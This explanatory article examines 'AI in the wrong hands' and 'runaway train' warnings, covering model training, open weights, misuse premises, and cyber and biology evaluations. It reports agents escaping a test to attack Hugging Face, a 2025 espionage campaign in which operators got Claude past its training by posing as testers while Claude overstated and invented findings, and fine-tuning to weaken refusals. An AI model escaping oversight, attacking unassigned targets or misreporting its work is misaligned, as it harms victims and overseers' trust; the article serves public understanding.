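# AI in the wrong hands and AI as a runaway train: two warnings in public debate

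## What the two warnings say

Two warnings recur in public debate about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). One is that the technology could end up in the wrong hands. The other is that it may be too late for anybody to make the companies building it slow down.

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, warned about the people who use AI in an interview that the American broadcaster NBC aired on 27 September 2026. He said that AI was already powerful enough to bring about a billion deaths and that no weapon had ever matched "people with ill intent using the latest AI tools". *Bill Gates warns AI is powerful enough to cause "a billion deaths"* (Scribner, 2026) took his words from excerpts that NBC released two days before the broadcast. The Fortune magazine article *'A billion deaths'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) framed the danger as AI "in the wrong hands".

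"You can't just step in front of the train and stop it," Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, published on 28 May 2025. He thought the only thing that would work was to steer the train a few degrees off its course.

The wrong-hands warning is that powerful AI will reach people who will use it to do great harm. The runaway-train warning is that nobody can stop or slow AI development any longer. Amodei's remark is a milder version of the second warning, since he thought AI development could be steered, and in September 2026 he asked the whole industry to slow down.

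### Two separate claims

Either warning could be true without the other. If governments had agreed to halt all training of new models, and every existing model did exactly what its user asked, the runaway-train warning would be false. The wrong-hands warning would still be true, because a model would help any user who asked how to make a poison. If instead companies let only vetted staff use their best models, criminals would have no access to those models. The runaway-train warning could still be true, because the companies could be racing each other to build systems they did not understand, with nobody able to stop them.

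Amodei and Gates illustrate the gap. Amodei brought up the train in an interview about employment, where he said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 per cent within one to five years. Ordinary employers buying a lawful product would cause those losses, not criminals. When an interviewer asked Gates whether AI systems were already beyond control, he said no, because "we can turn off the computer", according to International Business Times' *Bill Gates Warns Rogue Actors With AI Could Drive a Billion Deaths*. He wants the law to require monitoring of advanced models, but said he would not ask President Trump for a freeze.

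One speaker can also give several warnings at once, which makes them harder to tell apart. In August 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders warned that AI-designed viruses could, "in the wrong hands", lead to bioweapons that kill tens of millions of people. In the same statement, Common Dreams reported, he said that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had lost control of a model. These warnings concern misuse and loss of control, and both differ from the runaway-train claim.

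Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with the help of an AI system. Loss of control means an AI system acting against its operators' wishes in ways they cannot reliably stop. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, calls misuse "malicious use" and defines loss of control more strictly, requiring that the system operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. An AI system that slips out of a test, and that engineers later shut down, does not meet this stricter definition, though it arguably meets the looser one if nobody could have counted on stopping it in time.

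Some harms fit neither term neatly. An AI system might follow an instruction literally but violate its intent, because people leave much unsaid when they give orders. The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?* lists this as a separate route to catastrophe, between deliberate attack and a machine whose goals conflict with those of humans. Such a case is not misuse, because nobody meant harm. Whether it is loss of control depends on whether the operators notice and can intervene.

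News coverage tends to sort AI catastrophes into two categories. In September 2026, The New Indian Express divided them into self-improving AI that comes to control people and AI that a rogue state or criminals put to use. The runaway-train claim fits neither category because it is about an industry that is out of control. A company's engineers might be able to switch off every model they have built, while the company feels unable to leave the race because its rivals would overtake it. Someone could even think the industry unstoppable and look forward to the result.

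The two warnings are separate but connected. Bengio and colleagues observe that competition pressures developers to choose speed over managing risk. Hurried developers also have less time to build safeguards against misuse. Fear of AI in the wrong hands can in turn become a reason to hurry. The Straits Times reported that Amodei's September essay, which called for slower development, also argued that democracies should keep their lead in AI over autocracies as large as possible because a Chinese advantage would put the United States and the world in grave danger.

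### How companies make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can draft a contract, write software and answer questions about chemistry, whereas a chess program can only play chess. In July 2026, frontier models included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

Such a model is a neural network, made up of many layers of small computing units joined by connections of varying strength. The numbers that record those strengths are the model weights. They come from training rather than being written by hand. Anyone with a copy of the weights and powerful enough computers can run the model.

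Bengio and colleagues describe training in stages. Developers first collect and clean a vast amount of text, images and other data, much of it from the internet. They can also remove passages containing dangerous knowledge at this stage. In pre-training, the next stage, the model works through billions or trillions of examples, and the training software adjusts its weights slightly whenever it makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has absorbed a broad range of information, but developers have not yet adapted it to any particular purpose.

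In post-training, developers refine the model by rewarding the outputs they want and penalising the ones they do not. They rely on human ratings or, in mathematics and programming, on answers that software can check. They also train the model to be safer, for example by teaching it to refuse requests for help with a weapon. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which someone who gets hold of the finished weights does not have to pay.

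The company then builds a product around the model. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that connects several models, including GPT-5, to a chat window, web access and other software. The software around a model often includes filters that block harmful requests or answers. These filters run on the company's computers, separately from the weights, while the model's trained tendency to refuse is in the weights. A person with a private copy of the weights can therefore run the model without the filters, and can weaken the refusals with some further training.

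Software around a model can also turn it into an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line (a window for typing instructions to a computer). A chatbot asked about a faulty program explains the fault, while an agent can open the files, change the code, run it, read the error message and try again, with little or no human help. This matters for misuse because a criminal can have an agent do work as well as answer questions, and for loss of control because an operator has fewer chances to notice that something has gone wrong.

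### Who holds the weights and who only sends requests

Most people use a frontier model without having a copy of it, because the weights stay on servers that the developer owns or rents. A user's request goes to those servers, the model produces an answer there, and only the answer comes back. Businesses do the same through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send the requests. Because the model runs on servers the developer controls, the developer can monitor how people use it, refuse a request, close an account, or fix a fault for every user at once.

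An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Users run it on their own or rented machines, so the developer does not see what they ask and cannot make them install a correction. Hosting websites can remove a model, which deters casual wrongdoers, but a determined person can still find a copy saved or posted elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat the release of weights as irreversible.

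They also explain why people want such releases. Researchers can examine an open-weight model closely for flaws. A small company, or a group working on a language that the big developers neglect, can adapt one without paying for the original training. A hospital could run one without sending patients' records to an outside firm. Most people who download a model have no interest in removing its safeguards, and many would not know how.

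"Open-weight" and "open source" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. An open-source release ordinarily includes the training code and data as well as the weights, on terms that leave others free to use and change them. Meta's Llama models come with licence restrictions and without the training code. There are several steps between a secret model and a fully public one. Bengio and colleagues chose the examples below, which date from 2025 or earlier.

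| Kind of access | What an outsider can do | Who has the weights | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Developer only | Google's Flamingo |
| Hosted application | Use the model through a particular app or website | Developer or its host | Midjourney v7 |
| API | Send requests from other software | Developer or its host | Anthropic's Claude 4 |
| API with fine-tuning | Train the hosted model further for a special purpose | Developer or its host | OpenAI's GPT-5 |
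| Open-weight | Download, run and modify the model | Anyone who wants them | Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, code and data under a restrictive licence | Also study and run the training process, within the licence | Anyone who wants them | BigScience's BLOOM |

The fully closed row, which is easy to overlook, covers models that companies use internally before releasing them or without ever releasing them. Outsiders know little about how companies test or guard these models. A rule that applies only at public release would miss whatever happens before it.

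Arguments about AI in the wrong hands depend heavily on where a model sits in this table. If a model is hosted, a government that wants to stop a dangerous use can call the company, which can shut off access. With an open-weight model, most of the useful decisions come before the release. Theft would move a model from the upper rows to the lower ones without anyone deciding to publish it. The runaway-train warning depends instead on who has the chips and money to train the next model, whatever they later do with its weights.

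### Why developers cannot simply remove the dangerous parts

Dual use complicates the obvious answer to the wrong-hands warning, which is to build models that lack the harmful skills. Dual use means that the same knowledge or tools can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A system that can write working software can also help write malicious software, and one that finds a security hole can help the owner close it or an intruder exploit it. In one competition that Bengio and colleagues cite, an AI agent identified 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. Whether that ability helps or harms depends on who runs the agent, and Bengio and colleagues leave open whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

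Biology presents the same problem. Expert instructions for laboratory work can help a student develop a vaccine, but they may also help someone else grow a pathogen. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data, but the model may lose useful abilities as a result. They can also try to limit sensitive help to people with a legitimate reason, but this requires a host who can check who is asking, which an open-weight model doesn't have.

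### Why the debate grew louder in 2026

The worry is old. The mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, called for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems, but development continued. In 2026, both the evidence and the people voicing the worry changed.

The models had become more capable. In a 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that models of the class of Anthropic's Mythos already presented cyber risks, that biological risks might soon follow, and that serious risks from the autonomy of AI systems might come soon after. Bengio and colleagues, working from evidence published before December 2025, had judged that systems at the time lacked the capabilities for loss of control as they define it. Then, in July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test and into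 the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta soon reported breaches by their own models. Observers quoted in The New Indian Express pointed out that people had switched off some of the guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. The incidents are therefore weaker evidence about ordinary products than the headlines suggested, but they did show agents attacking targets that nobody had assigned to them.

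More than 1,000 employees of the major AI companies also signed a petition in late July calling for a mechanism to slow development. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, accused that company and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses people and improves itself. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (making AI systems act as people intend), publicly supported him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Within days Amodei called for slower development, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed.

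Sceptics have long suspected the industry of calling its products dangerous to advertise them, or to court regulation that would suit the largest firms. That suspicion is reasonable about a chief executive but harder to apply to an employee who resigns. Even a sincere forecast can be wrong, though, and the percentages that Coxon's colleagues and others have offered are personal judgements. The New Indian Express found no widely accepted estimate of how likely any of these catastrophes is or how soon one might come.

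## Who the wrong hands are

"The wrong hands" can mean criminals and terrorists, hostile states, the companies and governments that own the most capable systems, or the AI itself. Speakers often don't say which they mean. This matters because a measure that would stop a terrorist may have no effect on a government.

### Four meanings of the phrase

"The wrong hands" usually means terrorists and criminals. Amodei told the United Nations Security Council on 23 September 2026 that AI could enable bioterrorists to create biological weapons, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. Such people usually lack laboratories, money and expert colleagues, and the worry is that an AI model could make up for some of that.

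A hostile state already employs scientists, so AI would take their work further, whereas it would help a lone terrorist catch up with them. Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that people should worry about AI helping even Russia build worse things than the world has ever seen. Closing suspicious accounts would do little to stop a government that can train its own model or steal one.

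Other people mean the owners, such as a company or government that has every legal right to its AI but could use it to spy on citizens or to kill. Gates (2026) raised this danger alongside terrorism in *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates*. He argued that AI will let malicious people who are now fairly powerless do more harm, and will also concentrate power where it already exists. His example was autonomous weapons, which could let a government use lethal force without any human taking part in the decision.

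*Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a standard university textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, observes that the wrong hands might belong to the AI itself, which would mean that humans had lost control of it. Bill Gates has worried about this too. He told GeekWire, a technology news site in Seattle, that he had expected a lack of control to be many years away but was already seeing it. In NPR's *As AI execs worry publicly, Bill Gates would like a word* (2026), he listed AI controlled by bad people and AI outside human control as a single concern.

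The two dangers can overlap. Dan Hendrycks, director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, has suggested that malicious people might deliberately release an AI system that tries to harm humanity. That would begin as misuse and end as loss of control. Except in cases like this, the wrong-hands warning is about people, not the AI itself.

### Who has warned of what

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak gave the BBC a mild version of the warning in May 2023, about fraud rather than mass death. He said AI would make it easier for "bad actors" to trick others about who they are. Fortune reported that he wanted regulation to hold the big technology companies to account, because they felt they could "get away with anything". He doubted that regulators would get it right, since "the forces that drive for money usually win out".

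In the same month Gates told the American broadcaster ABC that everyone was scared "that a bad guy could grab it", and that AI might then drive cyberattacks. Bove, in *Bill Gates opposes Elon Musk’s call to pause new A.I. research* (2023), summed up Gates's position with the image of a runaway train, but the image was Bove's own. Gates argued that a pause would bind only the "good guys" and let everybody else catch up. By "bad guys" he seems to have meant rival developers at least as much as terrorists, since he spoke of them getting ahead.

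Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was more specific about the harm. At the Wall Street Journal's CEO Council, also in May 2023, he said that AI systems would "reasonably soon" be able to find zero-day exploits (ways into software through flaws its makers do not yet know about) or discover new kinds of biology. He wanted to be ready to stop "evil people" from misusing them, according to The Week's *How could AI cause human extinction?*.

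Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, said in Paris in February 2025 that companies will build powerful AI agents because agents are useful to business and science. He told Axios that the same usefulness makes them more powerful "in the wrong hands" (*Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*). In London that June, he told CNN that misuse worried him more than job losses did. Eadicicco and Stewart reported in *Google's DeepMind CEO has two worries when it comes to AI* that he described the problem as how to keep powerful systems from bad actors while letting good actors do "many, many amazing things" with them.

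By December 2025 he was calling cyberattacks on energy and water supplies the most obvious weak point. He thought they were "probably almost already happening", though perhaps not yet with very sophisticated AI, according to Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks*. In Dublin in October 2026 he described that year's hacking incidents as early warning shots. He thought current systems could not yet do as much damage as might become possible in the coming years, but that major incidents could begin as early as 2027, according to Rai's *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*.

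Gates has moved further than any of them. In July 2023 he wrote that the risks of AI were "real but manageable". In his annual letter of January 2026 he wrote that a group outside government using open-source AI tools to design a bioterrorism weapon was a greater risk than a natural pandemic, according to NDTV Profit's *Bill Gates Raises Alarm Over AI's Potential Role In Bioterrorism*. That August, around the time he published his long essay, he told the New York Times that a few people with access to advanced AI might be able to develop new pathogens, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026). In late September NBC broadcast the interview in which he spoke of a billion deaths. Two days later he told Ezra Klein of the New York Times that AI could already empower a bioterrorist to kill hundreds of millions, as Osmonbekov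 reported. He ranked this "imminent risk" above the more distant one of AI slipping out of human control.

When Gates said that AI could "drive events" that kill a billion people, he was describing how bad a disaster could get, and he gave no probability that it would happen. Israel National News' *Bill Gates warns AI could trigger events leading to 1 billion deaths* made clear that he was not predicting those deaths. Other coverage was less precise. Scribner, for example, opened by reporting that Gates could see a future in which AI wipes out humanity, although it then quoted him calling it "pretty hard to get to 100%".

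Gates does make claims about likelihood elsewhere. According to Tech Brew, a technology newsletter, he now rates bioterrorism as roughly 50 times as great a risk as a natural pandemic. This personal judgement is much bolder than the claim about scale, and a government choosing where to spend money would most need to check it.

Sam Altman's warning is about concentrated power, not a terrorist with a home laboratory. He told the Security Council on 23 September 2026 that no person, company or country should be able to use the most powerful models to impose a worldview on everybody else. According to Legit.ng's *OpenAI and Anthropic CEOs Warn UN Security Council* (2026), he added that anyone who claimed to be the only trustworthy steward of AI could use that belief "to justify almost anything else". ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) quoted him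 describing a path towards a world "where power is concentrated, decisions are opaque".

### Five premises

In its most common form, the one about terrorists and criminals, the warning needs five premises:

1. Some people want to cause mass harm.
2. They lack skill more than they lack will.
3. AI supplies the skill.
4. Nobody can limit access to people who mean well.
5. Defences will not keep up.

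Doubts about separate premises add up. Someone who gave each of the five premises an 80 per cent chance of being true, and treated them as independent, would put the chance that all five are true at only about 33 per cent. But most of the premises are matters of degree, so the danger can grow even if AI supplies only some of the skills and defences fail only partly.

**Some people want to cause mass harm.** Hardly anybody denies this outright, but there may be very few such people. Most terrorists have a cause and supporters, and a contagious disease would kill the supporters too. The same reasoning applies to states. Gates uses it in an interview covered by International Business Times, where he says he expects that China does not want bioterrorism or big attacks by groups outside government. The counterargument is that a few people are enough. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released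 the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground, with no political demand that anyone could have met.

**They lack skill more than motivation.** The same cult is good evidence of this. It had money and trained scientists, and it tried to make weapons from anthrax and botulinum toxin, but its biological attacks killed nobody. A sceptic can answer that driving a lorry into a crowd takes almost no skill and remains rare, which suggests that few people want to carry out such attacks. The sceptic can also cite Gates, who acknowledges in his essay that instructions for making bombs, biological weapons and computer viruses were on the internet long before AI became common. If ignorance had been the main obstacle, attacks should have multiplied then.

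There are two replies. First, reading instructions is much easier than carrying them out, and Gates claims that AI helps with both. Second, an attacker needs both the will and the skill, so a lack of skill can prevent attacks even when few people want to carry them out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one adult in ten million would release a deadly virus if it were easy, or about 600 people worldwide. If one in a thousand of them had the skill, the expected number of capable attackers would be less than one. If AI raised that share to one in ten, the expected number would be 60, even though nobody's intentions had changed.

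**AI supplies the skill.** Uplift is the technical word for how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the tools they had before. Gates thinks the uplift in biology is already enormous. He told Klein that small groups could use AI to make a pathogen "worse than smallpox", which once took the resources of a nation state. ynet's *ביל גייטס*, an Israeli report on a speech he gave in London about a month later, raises the objection that AI cannot create a pandemic on its own. It adds that a biological weapon still requires equipment, laboratory ability and practical work that a chatbot cannot replace. Aum's failure also supports this objection, because the cult's scientists had plenty of written information.

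The reply, which ynet also gives, is that AI may lower some of the barriers without removing them all, so that more people try. Trials that compare people working with and without a model can test how much it lowers them. The premise is much easier to defend for cyberattacks, which need no laboratory and which an AI agent can carry out itself. Schmidt's forecast about software flaws has held up well. Gates told Klein that models were finding flaws that experts had missed for decades, according to Veja's *IA já é capaz de matar milhões de pessoas*. But the warning's largest death tolls come from biology, where the case that AI helps attackers is most open to dispute. That case is strongest in computing, where a billion deaths are hard to imagine.

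**A developer can limit access to the models it hosts, but not to its competitors' models.** In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because it could launch cyberattacks. A developer can keep such limits on a model it hosts for as long as it likes. Gates worries mainly about open models, from which anyone can strip the safety mechanisms, and ynet adds that people also get round the protections on closed models. Much depends on how long a dangerous ability stays confined to hosted models before a freely available one matches it, which is part of the wider dispute over open weights. A delay of a few years would give hospitals and water companies time to prepare, but a few months might not be enough.

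One reply to the worry that defences will not keep up is that defenders can use AI too. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told the Security Council about the attack on his company: "We were attacked by AI, but more importantly, we defended ourselves with AI." Defences against biological attacks could also improve. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard University, has published proposals for a central system to screen orders of synthetic DNA, licences for sensitive laboratory equipment, and a network that would look for outbreaks in waste water, air and patients' records. None of these defences requires knowing in advance who the attacker is.

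Gates wrote that the best cybersecurity experts he knows are alarmed because attackers are gaining new abilities faster than defenders can repair flaws. An attacker needs only one way in, and many hospitals and public bodies run outdated software. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other organisations signed an open letter saying that defenders had limited time, perhaps only months, to prepare. Defences in biology also have gaps. Researchers at Microsoft used AI tools to redesign 72 regulated proteins, including the poison ricin, and ran the resulting DNA sequences through the screening software that DNA suppliers use. One program flagged just 23 per cent of them, NDTV Profit reported. The experiment tested the screening, not whether a beginner could make the poison. The researchers wanted suppliers to upgrade their software.

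Researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI. The results, published in July 2026, put the probability that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe within five years at 12 per cent, even if people took practical steps to reduce the risk. Rai's summary of the study defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, financial losses above 100 billion dollars, or comparable harm, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify. The survey therefore supports taking misuse seriously, but it offers little support for any particular death toll.

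### The drug designer and the bioterrorist

Of the five premises, the one about access raises the problem of telling dangerous users from legitimate ones, which would remain even if every model stayed on its developer's servers. Gates told NBC he wished it were easier to distinguish someone who wants to design a new drug from someone who wants to design "a tool of bioterrorism", as The Daily Beast's *Bill Gates Shares Chilling AI Prediction* quoted him.

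A chemist might want a medicine that reaches a particular organ and stays active there, and a poisoner might want a toxin that does the same. Both would ask the model how molecules get into that organ and what breaks them down. Both would also ask which candidates are poisonous, the chemist to discard them and the poisoner to keep them, and the correct answer would be the same list.

The company that hosts the model has several ways to tell a chemist from a poisoner, none of them reliable. It can ask for the purpose, but a poisoner can lie. It can check who is asking, for example by having a university or drug company vouch for its staff. This would stop many strangers, but it would also shut out a student or a small firm with no reputation, and it would miss an employee who had turned to crime. Or it can look at a whole series of requests, since a chemist will sooner or later ask about safe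 doses and clinical trials, while a poisoner may ask how to spread the substance or avoid detection. But a careful attacker can break the work into pieces and send them from separate accounts. People who order DNA can split their orders in the same way, so the Belfer Center wants a screening system that can detect this.

Screening is harder because dangerous users are rare. Suppose that a million people ask a model advanced questions about biology, ten of them mean harm, and a filter catches 90 per cent of the dangerous users while wrongly flagging only 1 per cent of the innocent ones. That would be a good filter, but it would flag about 10,000 innocent people along with nine dangerous ones, and miss the tenth. Fewer than one in a thousand of the people flagged would mean harm. If the company made the filter stricter, it would obstruct more scientists, and if it made the filter more lenient,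 it would miss more dangerous users. These figures are again invented, but any search for a few dangerous people in a large crowd has the same problem.

According to RadarOnline's *Bill Gates Warns AI Could Cause 'A Billion Deaths'* (2026), Gates concludes that somebody must monitor any sophisticated model and record what people do with it, because the two purposes are "so close". This is sensible as far as it goes, since records show a pattern that one request does not and help investigators after an attack. But records exist only where there is a host to keep them, and they would give whoever holds them a detailed account of what every scientist, journalist and political opponent has been asking.

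### The owners as the danger

Anyone who warns about AI in the wrong hands assumes that there are right ones. When Gates spoke of "good guys" in 2023, Bove remarked that the definition might be subjective. ABC asked Gates whether he could guarantee that the good guys would develop the more powerful AI. He answered that stopping them would guarantee the opposite. His answer is an argument for letting the good guys continue, but it doesn't explain how to identify them.

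The companies' promises are a weak guide to who the wrong hands are. In February 2025, Google removed from its published AI policy a pledge not to use the technology for weapons and surveillance. Four months later, Hassabis spoke in London about keeping AI from bad actors. Eadicicco and Stewart mention both events in the same article. Google might defend some of those uses as good, but trusting its judgment is a lot to ask of the public when it can change its definition of good use whenever it likes.

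Some critics think that the people to fear already have the technology. Mohamed Hussein and Granate Kim belong to No Azure for Apartheid, which campaigns against Microsoft's dealings with the Israeli army. In a Guardian essay, which Știrile ProTV's *Bill Gates avertizează asupra riscurilor IA* summarised, they alleged that the Israeli army had used AI tools to kill people in Gaza and, with American forces, in Iran. They also alleged that the US Department of Homeland Security had used tools such as Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, to monitor, arrest and deport immigrants on a large scale. These are campaigners' accusations, and each needs checking. Franzen (2026) takes a similar view in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, though he is a technology journalist who has been a fan of generative AI since 2022. He doubts that AI will exterminate humanity and worries more about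 people who use it to oppress and kill others. He thinks the Trump administration has supplied the clearest evidence yet of that danger.

The argument about governments and large companies is simpler than the one about terrorists. An army or a large company already has the skill and doesn't have to get around a filter to gain access. The harm requires only an owner willing to do it and no court, rival or electorate strong enough to prevent it. The harms are also familiar, since governments spied on their citizens and killed people long before AI. AI might change how many officials and soldiers have to cooperate.

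Terrorists are still a danger, because somebody could misuse a model at home even if every company and government behaved perfectly. A government could also use AI to crush its opponents without any terrorist being involved. Gates's essay describes both dangers, and AI-enabled weapons and concentration of power are both among the five risks with the highest expected severity in the survey of 272 experts.

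Reducing one of these dangers can make the other worse. Keeping the best models on a few companies' servers makes life harder for terrorists but leaves those companies with more power. Giving everyone the weights reduces the companies' power but helps terrorists. Altman's remark about the sole trustworthy steward is relevant because a company that believes only it can keep AI safe has a reason to keep AI to itself. The remark applies to OpenAI as much as to anyone. At the same Security Council session, Amodei said that Anthropic believed it had the best record in the industry for preventing these risks. That may well be true, but Altman was warning about this sort of belief.

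Outside supervision is the usual way to ease this conflict. Altman told the council that the most important decisions could not be left to "labs in San Francisco alone", and Gates wants governments to do the supervising. He admitted to NPR that the US government was trying to catch up. It had developed rockets and nuclear weapons itself but not AI, he said, so fewer of its people understood the technology. Hussein and Kim would have a different objection, since they already count that government among the wrong hands.

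## What people have done with AI to cause harm

The wrong-hands warning depends on AI giving people who want to cause harm abilities they lacked. A list of crimes committed with AI cannot prove this, because the criminals might have managed just as well without it.

The most reliable way to measure uplift is a randomised trial, in which researchers randomly choose who gets the AI. They can run one with laboratory work on a harmless virus. They cannot ask volunteers to attack real companies, so for cyberattacks they mostly test what a model can do by itself in a simulated network. Investigators also reconstruct real attacks and estimate how much speed or scale AI added, but without a control group.

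### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected someone using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations' computers. It attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002, and described the case that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

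Human operators chose the targets and got past Claude's training by posing as security testers. Anthropic estimated that Claude then carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Claude looked for weaknesses, exploited them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. The operators approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of what to take. In one sequence that Anthropic described, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

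Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, such as passwords that did not work or "secret" discoveries that were public information. The operators had to check its results, and Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The figure of 80 to 90 per cent describes how much of the work Claude did. It doesn't measure uplift, which depends on what the group would have achieved without Claude. GTG-1002 had money and the skill to build the system that directed Claude, and it relied mainly on security tools that anyone can download. Hackers this skilled could break into companies before AI. Claude gave them extra labour, which let them attack many organisations at once with few staff. Anthropic also predicts that less experienced groups could now mount attacks on this scale, but this case doesn't show whether they could.

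Nobody outside Anthropic could check much of its account. The company named no victims and published none of the technical traces, such as network addresses, that let other companies look for the same intruder. Security researchers complained about this when the report appeared, and some disputed that the attack was as autonomous as Anthropic claimed. The complaint is fair, since only Anthropic had the logs of what Claude did. But Anthropic itself disclosed the low success rate, which it would probably have left out if it were trying to exaggerate.

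### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, avoids the problem of hidden logs by staging attacks itself on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for practice. One range, called The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network. Attacking it takes 32 steps, from first scouting the network to fully taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

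AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every step, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in six of ten attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in three, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). In three of ten attempts, the newer version also completed a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system that no model had completed before.

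These results do not show that the models could do the same to a well-defended company. AISI gave the models access to the network, which a real intruder must first obtain. The range had no staff watching for intruders and lacked common defensive software. Setting off an alarm also had no penalty, whereas in a real company it may lead someone to disconnect the machine and end the attack.

A long attack gives defenders many chances to notice it. Suppose defenders had a 5 per cent chance (an invented figure) of spotting the intruder and shutting it out at each of 32 steps. Even a model that never made a technical mistake would finish only about 19 per cent of its attacks. If the chance were 10 per cent at each step, it would finish about 3 per cent.

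AISI has since addressed some of these objections. On 1 December 2026 it published results from Zero Energy, a cyber range that took five months to design, build and secure. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy had no route that its builders had deliberately left open, and it had stronger access controls and software that monitors each machine for signs of attack. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the protected research systems in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost 168 dollars.

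That is a much stronger result than the one in April, though it still falls short of an attack on a defended organisation. The simulated network was small and again had no security team, and it had no real users or cloud services. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and one of the protections built into Windows was off because it did not work well with the simulation. A mistake in the network's configuration also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said the results did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*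 reported. The lack of a security team in the test is little reassurance for a hospital with old software and no security staff.

AISI described its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Larger budgets, better supporting software or a person steering the model could improve its performance. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. But if a model can carry out a whole attack given only a goal, somebody with no skill could launch one, provided they had access to the model without its safeguards. Testing a model alone is therefore a better way to judge how much it would help an attacker in computing than in biology.

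Sceptics ask why there has been no disaster. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, they point out that GPT-5.5 launched without causing a catastrophe, even though it matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. This is evidence against the idea that catastrophe follows as soon as a capable model is on sale. It is weaker evidence about what such a model could do without safeguards, since the public versions have them.

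The Jakarta Post reported that separate AI-assisted attacks recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department. "AI-assisted" can describe anything from a well-written email to a complete break-in, so the label alone does not show that AI made the attackers more capable. The attacks that AI agents began without human direction in 2026 also show capability, but they are cases of loss of control, not misuse.

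### Beginners in a biology laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI helps beginners with laboratory work, such as keeping cells alive. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI.

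The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus not known to cause disease. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to choose. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

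The researchers registered their main measure in advance: whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily produce a difference of one person. The AI group did somewhat better in four of the five individual tasks. The difference was clearest in growing human cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without, but it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

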